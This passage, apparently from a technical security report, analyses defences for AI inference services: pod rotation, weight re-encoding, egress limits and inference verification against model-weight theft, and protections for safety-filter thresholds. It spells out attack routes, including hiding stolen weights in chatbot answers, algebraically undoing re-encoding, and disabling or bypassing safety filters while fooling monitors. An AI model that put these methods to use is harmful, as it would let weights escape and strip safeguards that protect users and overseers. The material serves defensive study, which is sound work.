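Staggering also has a security drawback, because the servers are never all fresh at the same time. With one spare and 100 working servers, a full round of ten-minute restarts takes about 17 hours. An intruder who can move between servers within minutes could leave each machine before it restarts and return afterwards. To prevent this, the operator can start a second set of servers, switch all the traffic to it and destroy the first set. Each round uses about as many machine-hours as staggering does, but the operator needs twice the usual number of accelerators at once.

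A compromise is to mix fast and full restarts. On LMSYS's figures, a 32-second restart every hour plus a full restart every day would use up about 1.5% of capacity, compared with 15% for a full restart every hour. The engine would be at most an hour old, and the weights in memory at most a day old.

### ADA, a proposal for rotating AI services

*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rotation specifically for AI services on Kubernetes. When a pod reaches the age set by `rotationInterval`, a controller has Kubernetes replace it with a new one from the original image. The controller can also replace a pod when monitoring software reports something suspicious.

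The new pod has a new network address, empty memory and empty temporary storage, but by default ADA doesn't change stored files or configuration. If an intruder had raised a filter's threshold in a shared configuration file, every new pod would load the raised threshold. Sheriff and colleagues also say that rotation makes stolen credentials useless. That can be true of a credential that Kubernetes issues to one pod and cancels when it deletes the pod, but a stolen storage password that all the pods share would still work. Sheriff and colleagues separately recommend changing secrets on the same schedule as the pods.

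The operator chooses the rotation interval, and Sheriff and colleagues don't recommend one. They propose measuring how long intruders keep their access, how much extra effort intruders need, and how rotation affects the service's speed, uptime and overhead, but report no results. They didn't test ADA against an attacker. They acknowledge that a thief may finish before the next rotation and that the method depends on Kubernetes itself being secure.

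One of their example rules suggests that the design still needs testing on a real model. The rule responds to an alert about high accelerator use by removing the pod's accelerators and limiting the pod to 256 MiB of memory. A busy inference server always uses its accelerators heavily, and a large model can't run in 256 MiB, so the rule could shut down a healthy service.

One of ADA's designers works for R6 Security, which offers a related product. An article about the product by ussphoenix, *AI Inference Is Static. Attackers Know It*, sums up the approach as "We rotate the environment, not the model". There is little other research to compare it with, and *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (2026) also notes that few studies cover defences for AI models deployed in Kubernetes.

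### A test with an attacker who comes back

In *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar defence against repeated attacks on a deliberately vulnerable web application rather than an AI service. Their system, SH4CS, runs a small monitoring program beside each container. When the program detects a break-in followed by malicious commands, it makes the container look unresponsive, so Kubernetes restarts the container from a clean image.

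The attack scripts guessed a password and then injected commands into the application or its database. In 20 runs of two attacks each, SH4CS detected every attack and the restart removed whatever the attacker had planted. Detection took 3 to 4 seconds on average, and the restart took 9 to 10 seconds. But every attack succeeded, including those on freshly restarted containers. Gijsen and colleagues conclude that the attacks and restarts would continue indefinitely unless someone fixed the flaw.

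During longer series of attacks, Kubernetes began to delay the restarts after the fifth, because it treats frequent restarts as a sign of a broken program. ADA should avoid this delay because it replaces the whole pod. SH4CS also did not respond to a second identical attack within 60 seconds of the first, because of a setting meant to prevent overreaction.

This kind of triggered restart would work much less well for a large model. Suppose an attacker needs one minute to break in again and the monitor notices after four seconds. With a 10-second restart, the server is clean and working for $60/(60+4+10)$, or 81%, of the time. With LMSYS's full start of 527 seconds, that falls to 10%. The attacker could use the defence to keep the service offline most of the time. A fixed timer avoids this problem because attackers can't trigger it.

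### What survives a rotation

Replacing a pod removes an intruder only from that pod. The rest of the system stays as it was:

| What survives | Why | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the image | Every new pod contains it | A patched image |
| Stolen credentials | They work from other machines | Cancelling and replacing them |
| Control of Kubernetes | Kubernetes performs the rotation | Rebuilding its control servers |
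| Altered files on shared storage | The new pod loads them | Restoring the files from a trusted copy |
| Malware in the host's operating system | All the pods on a host share it | Reinstalling the host |
| Malware in host or accelerator firmware | Reinstalling the host may not overwrite it | Rewriting the firmware or replacing the part |

An intruder may be able to get from the pod to the system that controls it. Aqua Security describes an attack scenario in which an intruder reads a Kubernetes token stored inside the pod, uses it to log in to the cluster's control interface, and starts moving to other pods. How far the intruder can get depends on the permissions the operator has given the token. With enough permissions, the intruder could turn off the rotation or change which image it installs. The controller that performs the rotation is also an attractive target because it needs permission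 to delete and create pods. Gijsen and colleagues found that their monitoring tools needed their own access controls so that an attacker couldn't use them to trigger or block restarts.

Rotating virtual machines replaces more software than rotating pods, because each virtual machine has its own operating system. But neither method changes the physical host or the accelerator, and the next server may well run on the same ones. An operator could reinstall hosts on a slower schedule, perhaps monthly, and check firmware at the same time. An intruder who compromised the host or firmware could still stay for weeks between checks.

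### Three flaws in inference servers

Some flaws take only a moment to exploit. The vLLM flaw in the first section, CVE-2026-22778, affected public servers running models that accept video. According to Kodem Security's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an attacker could take over such a server without an account by sending it a malicious video link. Hourly rotation would rarely have interrupted the attack, since the attacker could prepare elsewhere. It could have helped afterwards by deleting any hidden program in the pod, cutting its connection to the attacker and perhaps stopping a slow search of the internal network. But the attacker could have used the link again until the server was patched.

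An attack through CVE-2026-5760, a flaw in SGLang, would be harder to remove by rotation because the attacker's code is in the model's files. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attacker could hide commands in a template, the part of a model's files that sets how the server lays out a prompt. SGLang would run the commands if an operator downloaded the model and someone then used a particular feature. As with the poisoned vLLM repository in the first section, a rotation that loaded the same files would bring the attacker's code back. The operator would have to remove the model and fix SGLang so that another poisoned model couldn't do the same thing.

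Long start-up times can help an attacker who only wants to cause an outage. *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) describes a flaw in how vLLM handled prompts that a client had already converted into numbers. A malicious prompt could crash the server and might also let the attacker run code on it. A restart would bring the server back, but if each one took almost nine minutes, about seven such prompts an hour could keep it out of service almost continuously. Scheduled rotation would only add to the downtime.

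Switching to a different inference engine at each rotation may not avoid such flaws, because engines can share them. *Copy-paste vulnerability hits AI inference frameworks at Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft* (Sharma, 2025) reported that developers had copied the same kind of flaw from Meta's Llama Stack into vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, among others. The Hacker News noted that vLLM had needed a fix for the same type of template flaw as SGLang. Alternating between vLLM and SGLang would still block attacks that depend on the details of one program, such as its memory layout, but it wouldn't have removed either of these shared flaws.

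## Why model weights need a different kind of renewal

Restoring a server replaces its code but not its weights. A thief who has copied half of a model can therefore still copy the other half afterwards.

### Stealing a model in pieces

Suppose a model's weights take up 500 GB and an intruder can send out 1 MB a second without attracting attention. The theft takes

$$\frac{500{,}000\ \text{MB}}{1\ \text{MB/s}} = 500{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 5.8\ \text{days}.$$

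An operator who restores the server every day forces the thief to break in six times. The thief copies 86.4 GB on each of the first five days and the remaining 68 GB on the sixth. They only have to remember where they left off, and the pieces fit together because they all come from the same file. If getting back in takes an hour, daily restoration adds five hours to a theft that would otherwise take nearly six days.

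The extra break-ins give the operator more chances to notice. A theft that takes time $T$ requires $\lceil T/I \rceil$ entries if the system is renewed at interval $I$. If each entry carries an independent 1% risk of detection, the six entries needed with daily restoration carry a total risk of about 6%. Hourly restoration would require 139 entries and raise the risk to 75%. But restoration only forces the thief to break in again, and doesn't erase the data already copied. If it did, this thief would have to send 5.8 MB a second to finish within a day, and would never finish at 1 MB a second.

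### How compression shortens the theft

The thief doesn't have to send all 500 GB. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an intruder who hides the weights in a chatbot's answers to accounts the intruder controls. If compression makes the model $k$ times smaller, the theft takes

$$T = \frac{M}{k\,E\,N\,s}$$

days, where $M$ is the model's size in bits, $E$ the number of bits each account receives per day, $N$ the number of accounts, and $s$ the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

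In the paper's example, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts each receive ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that text can carry hidden data. Stealing the weights takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression ($k = 32$). If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four with it. If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, compression raises the chance of completing the text-only theft undetected from 0.25% to 83%.

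A thief can compress a model much more than its operator can, because only the operator needs the compressed version to run quickly. Brown and colleagues divide the weights into small groups and replace each group with the closest entry in a short list, then treat the remaining errors the same way. The thief later rebuilds the model and repairs the damage with some extra training. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

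| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost very little at 14-times compression. The larger one lost more at lower compression, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier, and say compression of up to 100 times may be possible. Their evidence for the highest figures is that a version of Llama 3 70B compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter stayed numerically close to the original, but they didn't test whether it still worked.

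Compressing the 500 GB model 14 times shrinks it to about 36 GB, which takes ten hours to send at 1 MB a second. The thief can then steal the whole model in a single break-in between two daily restorations, as they can with any compression above 5.8 times. If the operator already stores the model at 8 bits per parameter, the thief can compress it only seven times further, but the transfer still takes less than a day. The thief has to run the compression on the server, where the extra work might lead to their detection.

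Brown and colleagues also tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this raised the number of bits a thief needs by only 3–10%.

### What would reset a thief's progress

To make partial copies worthless, the operator would have to change the weights themselves. Weight re-encoding means storing the same model in a different numerical form or layout that can't be used without a secret. If the operator picks a new secret every day, and Monday's pieces don't fit with Tuesday's, a thief has to copy all the weights within one day.

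Re-encoding would therefore stop only a thief who sends data too slowly to copy the whole model before the next change. For a compressed model of 36 GB that is re-encoded daily, that means slower than about 0.4 MB a second. The protection also fails if the thief can realign pieces from different days or get the server to undo the encoding.

Brown and colleagues examine one such scheme, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. It changes the attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate each word to the others. In its simplest form, an attention layer uses two tables of weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The defender picks a random invertible matrix $O$ and replaces the tables with

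$$W_Q' = O^{-\top} W_Q, \qquad W_K' = O\,W_K.$$

$O^{-1}$ and $O$ cancel out, so the product stays the same and the model gives the same answers, even though the numbers in both tables have changed. Every few minutes, a scheduler picks a new $O$, wipes the accelerator's memory and loads the changed weights.

The thief can also use the unchanged product to line up the pieces. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition breaks the product into the same parts in every period, whatever $O$ was. Brown and colleagues took a layer they had realigned this way from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, put it into a smaller model, and got it working with only tens of training steps. Recovering every layer at once was much harder. They also added noise to the weights to spoil the calculation. This increased the thief's error by nearly 50% and lowered MMLU performance by 6%, but they expect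 a skilled attacker to filter the noise out.

A thief may not even need to realign the weights. The changes cancel out within each layer, so a complete layer copied on Monday works with one copied on Tuesday. If the 500 GB model has 100 equal layers, each takes 83 minutes to copy without compression and about six minutes with it. The scheme also doesn't change the feed-forward layers, which usually hold most of a model's weights.

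### Re-encoding the boundaries between layers

A stronger scheme changes how the layers fit together. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, designed it for a large model that many participants train and run jointly, each holding only a few consecutive layers. A participant could try to collect the whole model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name. To prevent this, two neighbouring participants periodically agree on a random invertible matrix $T$. One multiplies it into the weights $V$ that produce its output, and the other multiplies the inverse into the weights $U$ that receive it:

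$$V \leftarrow VT, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U.$$

Both then delete $T$. Layers from different periods no longer fit together, because joining them would require the product of all the matrices used in between.

Renewing the weights every 30 seconds made answers 3% slower and used 10% more accelerator memory. After 10,000 renewals, two small models running in 32-bit arithmetic still predicted text as well as before. Long and colleagues also tried to repair a mismatched set of layers by training it, which took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch.

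That is a much better result than for the attention scheme, but it depends on no attacker ever holding all the layers at once. An intruder on an ordinary inference server can read both sides of every boundary, which makes the encoding easy to undo. They pick enough rows of $V$ to form an invertible square matrix $S$, and send out $VS^{-1}$ and $SU$ instead of $V$ and $U$. After the defender's next change, the same rows form $ST$, and the same calculation gives

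$$(VT)(ST)^{-1} = VS^{-1}, \qquad (ST)(T^{-1}U) = SU.$$

The thief sends the same numbers in every period, apart from rounding errors, however often the defender changes $T$. An operator could try to restore the missing condition by spreading the layers over several machines. Large models often run that way already, but those machines usually have the same software and administrators, so one exploit or stolen password may give access to all of them.

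### Shuffling the weights in memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) keeps the values of the weights the same but changes where they are stored in the accelerator's memory. Inference engines normally place each table of weights in one continuous block of memory, in the order in which the model uses them. Someone who gets a raw copy of the memory can therefore work out where each layer starts and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents over 2 MB memory pages. It can reshuffle the pages while the model is in service. The engine keeps working because it uses virtual addresses, which stay the same when CloakLM updates the list that maps them to physical locations.

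The attacker in this case is outside the server's software, and might be another customer of the same data centre or someone who has attached a device to the connection between the processor and the accelerator. Jain and colleagues tested an attack that copies the memory and tries different orderings until the model gives a known correct answer. The attack reconstructed 11 GB of a model on an ordinary vLLM server in about eight hours, but couldn't reconstruct even 64 MB in that time when the server used CloakLM.

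A reshuffle took about 1.6 seconds on one accelerator, and performance stayed stable with a reshuffle every 1,500 model steps. CloakLM also floods the connection to the accelerator with meaningless traffic while the weights load, to slow down anyone copying the memory. Copying 48 GB then took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. Loading also slowed by a little over a second per billion parameters. If that trend continued, a model with 250 billion parameters (500 GB at 16 bits) would take nearly five minutes longer to load at every restart.

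Reshuffling doesn't make previously copied pages useless, because each page still contains the same numbers. A thief can collect pages over several weeks, discard the duplicates and face the same task of putting them in order as someone who copied them all in an hour. That task may also be easier than the test by Jain and colleagues suggests, because they tried orderings of whole blocks of memory and didn't test an attacker who uses the numbers themselves to judge which pages belong together.

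CloakLM doesn't protect against an intruder on the server, who can read the translation list or request the weights in order from the engine. Jain and colleagues explicitly exclude this attacker. CloakLM therefore offers almost no protection against the break-ins that scheduled restoration is meant to address.

### Shuffling the weights in a file

*AI-MTD* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) protects the model file in storage or on its way to a customer. The program shuffles the weights and gives a separate service the mapping needed to restore their order. An authorised customer fetches the file and the mapping and rebuilds the model. The attacker may read, copy or alter the file, but can't break into the service that hands out mappings.

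Shuffling a 2,500 MB model took 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for encrypting it. This overstates shuffling's speed advantage, because the test used Fernet, an encryption tool that processed only about 140 MB a second, while processors with built-in encryption instructions can encrypt gigabytes a second. Encryption also hides the values of the weights, which shuffling leaves readable.

Despite its name, AI-MTD moves the weights only once. An operator could reshuffle the file every day under a new mapping, which would make it harder to combine pieces stolen from storage on different days. Encrypting the file under a new key each day would give the same protection, and the security of encryption is better understood. Either way, the server puts the weights back into usable form before running the model. Gilkarov and Dubin accept that if an attacker has compromised the customer's machine,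 it is already too late.

### Using the loader against the defender

Any program that turns encoded weights into usable ones is a target for the deputy attacks described earlier. An intruder who controls the server can let the loader fetch today's secret and decode the weights, then copy them from memory.

Some designs try to prevent this by putting disguised weights on the accelerator, while a hardware-isolated part of the main processor keeps the secret and corrects the results. Researchers have proposed many versions, mostly for models on customers' devices. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), one design alters only about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the original values in the isolated part. Others reorder the weights, rescale them or add a mask.

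Attackers have broken a series of these disguises by comparing the hidden weights with a public model:

- **ShadowNet** reordered its weights and added random noise. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes how to remove the noise, which has a very different distribution from real weights, and then put each group of weights back in the position of its closest match in the public model.
- **ArrowCloak** added a more elaborate mask to stop later attacks of this type. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) removes the mask with singular value decomposition and then finds the best one-to-one match with the public weights. The attack needs no access to the isolated part and no questions to the model.

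Both attacks work on models that companies have adapted from public ones. If a company trained its model from scratch and never released it, attackers have nothing to compare it with. Periodic re-encoding might change that, because each new period gives the thief another disguised version of the same weights to compare.

The isolated part can also leak the secret directly. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a design that saves time by preparing random noise in advance and reusing it. The attacker sends the isolated part inputs that each have a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, and watches where the 1 comes out. One input per position reveals a layer's complete secret order, and repeating this for every layer leaks all the weights. A typical layer has a few thousand positions, so the whole attack could probably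 finish well within any practical renewal interval.

### Secrets that expire

Cryptographers solved a simpler version of this problem in the 1990s. In 1991, Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung described a mobile adversary, who moves from machine to machine and may eventually break into all of them, but never controls more than a limited number at once. In 1995, Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Yung described proactive secret sharing, a method for keeping a secret from such an adversary indefinitely.

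In its simplest form, two servers each hold a random-looking number, called a share, and the shares add up to the secret. Suppose they count modulo 100, so only the last two digits matter, and the secret is 42. On Monday, the servers hold 70 and 72, which add up to 142 and so give 42. Overnight, they agree on a random number, say 35. The first server adds it to its share and the second subtracts it, leaving 5 and 37, which still add up to 42. They then erase the old shares and the 35.

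A thief who copied 70 from the first server on Monday and 37 from the second on Tuesday gets 7. The thief has learned nothing about the secret, because the overnight number was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. To learn the secret, the thief would have to break into both servers on the same day.

The general version tolerates some broken or dishonest servers. The secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial $f$ of degree $t$, and server $i$ holds $f(i)$. Any $t+1$ shares determine the polynomial, while $t$ shares reveal nothing. To refresh the shares, the servers jointly generate a random polynomial $g$ of the same degree with $g(0) = 0$, and each computes

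$$f_{\text{new}}(i) = f(i) + g(i).$$

The secret stays the same because $f_{\text{new}}(0) = f(0)$. Old and new shares lie on different curves, so combining them doesn't recover the secret. No server ever has to reassemble the secret.

Splitting the weights into shares and refreshing them regularly would make a thief's partial copy useless after each refresh, which the schemes above can't do. The thief also couldn't compress the shares to copy them faster, since each one consists of random numbers and is at least as large as the model. A thief limited to 1 MB a second from each server would need 5.8 days to copy one set of shares, and the operator could refresh them every night.

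It is hard to run the model without putting the weights back together. Multiplying an input by each share separately and adding the results takes little compute, but an intruder who sees enough inputs and combined results can calculate the weights, much like the attacker who watched where each 1 came out. The servers therefore have to keep the intermediate results in shares too, and exchange messages for every step that isn't a simple sum. Ye Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that their three-server system, PUMA, took around five minutes to generate one token (a word or part of a word) with the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take about 17 hours. Researchers have since worked on faster methods, but Long and colleagues still describe the overhead of cryptographic solutions as prohibitive at scale.

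Proactive sharing is already practical for the key that decrypts the stored weights, because the key is only a few dozen bytes long. Several key servers could hold shares of it that are refreshed regularly, so a thief who broke into one server this month and another next month could not combine their shares to recover the key. However, a thief who broke into the inference server would still find the decrypted weights in memory.

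### Limiting what can leave

If the operator can't make stolen pieces expire, they can try to stop the pieces from leaving. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over that connection, whatever method they used. The cap works even if the operator never notices the intruder.

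*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for protecting AI models against the most capable states, requires such a cap. The machines that hold the weights sit in an enclave, and hardware limits the data flowing out of it. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft gives no number for the limit, which organisations must set according to the model's size and the attackers they expect. It assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and suggests keeping those outputs small by removing the model's written reasoning before they leave the enclave.

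The relevant size here is the compressed one, 36 GB. To make stealing that much data take a year, the operator would have to limit all outgoing data to about 1.1 KB a second, which is enough for nearly 300 tokens of plain text a second. By comparison, Brown and colleagues cite Sam Altman's 2024 statement that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, which is more than a million a second. The limit also has to cover all copies of the model together, because a thief could take a different piece from each server.

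Compressing the answers allows a tighter cap. Rinberg and colleagues use a small language model, known to both sides, to predict the text, so the sender transmits only the information the model fails to predict. Versions trained for particular topics compress text to about 1.5 bits per token. The 1.1 KB limit would then allow about 6,000 tokens a second, which might be enough for a company's internal research model but not for a popular chatbot.

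They also tested a far stricter arrangement, in which a strong model could send only ten yes-or-no answers to questions from a weaker model outside. On easier tests, the weaker model then solved 23–72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved before, and on harder tests it solved 7–38%. Much of the improvement on the easier tests came from the questioning itself, since the weaker model did almost as well when it answered its own questions. The strong model was also given the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use.

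### Checking the answers for hidden data

Inference verification narrows the hidden channel without limiting honest answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model's random choices are generated from a starting number, called a seed, and can be reproduced. A trusted server can take a recorded question, answer and seed, run the model again, and check whether it would have chosen the same tokens.

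Small rounding differences between runs mean the tokens don't always match. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in those choices. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers calculated that less than 0.5% of the information in the answers could carry stolen data, which makes theft more than 200 times slower. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about a day. Compressing the model to a fourteenth of its size would cut that to about two weeks.

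Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it because the trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass, and it only has to check a random sample. But the intruder must not be able to predict the sample, alter the records, or send data out by another route. The trusted server also needs protection against whatever let the intruder into the first server. The tests covered ordinary text generation by models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, without the common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one.

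The table applies these measures to the 500 GB model and a thief who can otherwise send out 1 MB a second. It assumes that re-encoding leaves the weights compressible.

| Defence | Without compression | Compressed 14 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 days | 10 hours |
| Daily restoration | 5.8 days, six break-ins | 10 hours, one break-in |
| Daily re-encoding that the thief can't undo | Never finishes | 10 hours |
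| Egress limit of 10 KB a second | 1.6 years | 6 weeks |
| Verification that leaves 0.5% of the channel | 3.2 years | 12 weeks |
| The egress limit and the re-encoding together | Never finishes | Never finishes |

Re-encoding is most useful when combined with a limit, because the limit keeps the thief below the threshold. Re-encoding is also the only measure in the table that nobody has yet made work against an intruder who can read the whole model. An operator who has to choose would get more from the limit or from verification.

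Restoration can at least help to trace a theft. Brown and colleagues hide a 128-bit mark in a layer's weights to record when and where a copy was in use. Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds, and they could still read it after further training. An operator could add a new mark at every restoration, then use the mark in a stolen model to identify which server it came from and on which days. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it.

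### Repairing altered weights

Restoration works much better when an intruder has changed the weights rather than copied them. Some attacks flip individual bits in memory. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. An intruder might also replace the whole file with a version trained to ignore safety rules. Loading a verified copy of the original undoes either change.

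The server verifies the copy by computing its fingerprint and comparing it with a signed reference value. Gilkarov and Dubin tested this kind of check on 129 models after hiding data in their weights, and it detected the changes in all 129. The detection comes from the fingerprint, which works just as well without shuffling. The check can only show that the file hasn't changed since someone made the reference, so it misses earlier alterations, including backdoors planted during training.

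The server also has to load the weights from the verified copy, which rules out the fast restarts that reuse weights already in an accelerator's memory.

Re-encoding can also preserve an intruder's changes. In the scheme by Long and colleagues, the participants transform the weights they already hold. If an intruder has added $\Delta$ to $V$, the next step produces $(V+\Delta)T$, the altered model in a new form. The attention scheme avoids this if the operator makes each version from a protected original. Each version then has a different fingerprint, so a trusted machine has to compute a new reference value every time.

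Between restorations, inference verification may reveal an alteration, because the trusted server runs the original weights and would often choose different tokens. Rinberg and colleagues cite a test in which such a comparison almost always needed no more than 300 tokens to detect a model with weights rounded to 4 bits. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase would be much harder to catch, since the altered model could match the original on every sampled request without the phrase.

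## What renewal can do for safety filters

Renewal helps with only some of the ways a safety filter can fail. Someone may alter the filter's code or settings, or requests may stop passing through it. A filter can also run as its operator intended and still let a harmful request through, because most filters are trained models, which make mistakes.

| Failure | Reinstalling | Diversifying the code | Retraining |
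|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the filter's code or settings | Helps if the clean copy includes the altered part | May stop a script that alters code, but not a change to settings | Doesn't help |
| Requests go around the filter | Helps only if it also restores the routing rules | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| A harmful request passes an intact filter | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | May help until attackers adapt |

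Reinstalling or recompiling a filter doesn't change the scores it gives, so a harmful request that passed the old copy will also pass the new one. To block that request, the operator has to change the trained model or the threshold.

### A changed threshold on one server

Suppose a service has 20 servers, each handling ten requests a second, and its filter should block one request in 10,000. An intruder raises the blocking threshold on one server from 0.8 to 1.1, which no score can reach. The operator could rely on daily restoration to reset the threshold, or could use a monitoring program that keeps comparing it with a signed value.

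To create the signed value, the operator puts the threshold and a version number in a short record and signs it with a private key that is not stored on the servers. The monitoring program can check the signature with a public key, but an intruder can't use that key to sign a different threshold. The version number stops the intruder from reusing an old record with a looser threshold.

| Defence | Average exposure | Longest exposure | Harmful requests let through, on average |
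|---|---|---|---|
| Daily restoration | 12 hours | 24 hours | 43 |
| Hourly comparison | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.8 |
| Comparison every minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 0.03 |

The averages assume that the change comes at a random moment and that the harmful requests are part of ordinary traffic. Even a minute is long enough for an intruder who wants a single forbidden answer. To prevent that, the filter itself has to check the signature whenever it uses the threshold, which should take well under a millisecond.

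An intruder with full control of the server could instead change the threshold in the running filter's memory and leave the signed record alone, or alter the monitoring program so that it always reports a match. The monitor is harder to alter if it runs on another machine, but it still relies on data from the server.

Restoration can also bring the altered threshold back, either from a shared file, as with ADA, or because the operator made the new image by copying the altered server. It can even spread the change if servers read the shared file only when they start. Altering the file would not affect the 20 running servers at first, but daily restoration would give all of them the altered threshold within a day. With signed settings, a new server could be programmed not to start until it had a valid record.

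Some changes are honest mistakes, as when an engineer loosens a threshold while investigating complaints and forgets to change it back. Engineers call the gradual build-up of such changes configuration drift. Restoration may correct it without anyone noticing, whereas comparing the current settings with the intended ones shows the operator that something has changed and roughly when. If an intruder made the change, that warning may be more useful than the correction, because the intruder probably still has access.

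### Refusing to answer without the filter

Comparing settings doesn't help if requests bypass the filter. The operator can deal with this by making the rest of the service depend on the filter's result. In *SAFESHIELD*, for example, an output check must choose "release" or "block" before the user sees an answer. An operator could add a rule that the gateway sends no answer without a signed "release" for that answer. If an intruder then bypassed the filter, users would get errors instead of unfiltered text.

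*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to produce such evidence. A wrapper program contains a publicly known filter and its configuration, and everything that goes into or out of the AI agent passes through the wrapper. The wrapper runs in hardware-isolated memory. For each question $x$ and answer $r$, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the wrapper together with

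$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r).$$

The user checks the signature and compares the wrapper's fingerprint with the published program's. Because $d$ depends on the question and answer, nobody can attach the evidence to a different answer. The agent itself can stay private.

This design lets users check that a company is running the filter it promised. Someone looking for forbidden answers would accept one without a signature, so the operator's own gateway has to do the checking to prevent misuse. That makes the gateway the obvious target for attackers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes also running the routers that pass requests to language models in isolated hardware. It ties each router's signed evidence to the key for the current encrypted connection, so a different machine can't present that evidence as its own.

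Attestation can also miss a change of settings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signed fingerprint covers the *initial* code and configuration. If the filter later reads its threshold from an outside file, an intruder can change the threshold without changing the fingerprint. Hardware flaws can also let attackers forge attestations, and *Crossroads* (2026) cites attacks that did this on commercial isolation hardware.

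The rule also inconveniences honest users. Every filter crash stops the service, and a gateway that waits for a signature on the complete answer can't show the text as the model writes it. The filter could shorten this delay by signing one passage at a time.

### Test requests and unpredictable checks

An operator can also send requests that the filter ought to block and raise an alarm if one gets through. These tests check the whole path, including the routing rules, without any special hardware. Suppose an intruder has made the filter ignore one request in ten, chosen at random. Each test then has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and 44 tests have a

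$$1 - 0.9^{44} \approx 99\%$$

chance of revealing it at least once.

Tests are less likely to detect a selective change. If the intruder has exempted only their own account, tests from other accounts won't reveal it. If they have raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, only a test request that scores between those values will reveal the change, so the operator has to include borderline requests. The operator also has to keep changing the requests, or an intruder could learn to recognise them and keep the filter blocking them.

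The timing should vary too, since an intruder can work around a fixed schedule. If the tests run at random times, once an hour on average, an intruder who switches the filter off for five minutes has an 8% chance of being caught, which rises to 92% if they do it every day for a month. As with ASPIRE's changing code guards, unpredictability works best against an attacker who needs to stay undetected for a long time.

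### Classifiers that keep changing

When a harmful request gets past an intact filter, the operator needs a filter that judges it differently. Researchers have tried to do this by regularly replacing the trained model. Most of this work is on image and software classifiers, which attackers can fool with small, carefully chosen changes to the input.

Morphence (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses a pool of models instead of one. Each is a copy of the same original model with random noise added to its weights. The operator retrains each copy to recover its accuracy, using a different altered version of the training data, for example with the pictures rotated. Some copies also train on examples of attacks. For each input, Morphence returns the answer of the most confident model. After a set number of queries, a new pool replaces the old one.

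In the tests, each pool had ten models and lasted for 1,000 queries. On handwritten digits, one strong attack reduced a single model's accuracy to zero, even after that model had trained on attacks, while Morphence still got 98% right. On small colour photographs, Morphence's accuracy under the same attack was 41–45%, compared with about 1% for the single model. However, the attackers prepared these inputs using the original model, which doesn't answer queries in Morphence, so the attack wasn't designed for this defence.

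In another test, the attacker sent queries to Morphence itself and used the answers to refine the attack. Morphence classified 98% of the digits correctly, compared with 59% for the single model trained on attacks. On the photographs, Morphence did hardly any better than the single model, at 61–63% compared with 59%.

Amich and Eshete also measured the effect of renewal separately. They found inputs that fooled the first pool, then tried them on later pools. About 87% of the altered digits stopped working, but only about 21% of the altered photographs did, so an attacker could reuse nearly four-fifths of them after a renewal. The pools all come from the same original model and similar data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

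Training new models also limits how often the operator can replace the pool. In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) warn that without renewal, an attacker can eventually map the pool, which then becomes a "sitting target". If making a pool takes time $T_n$, answering a query takes $T_q$, and $K$ pools are waiting in reserve, the number of queries per pool, $Q$, has to satisfy

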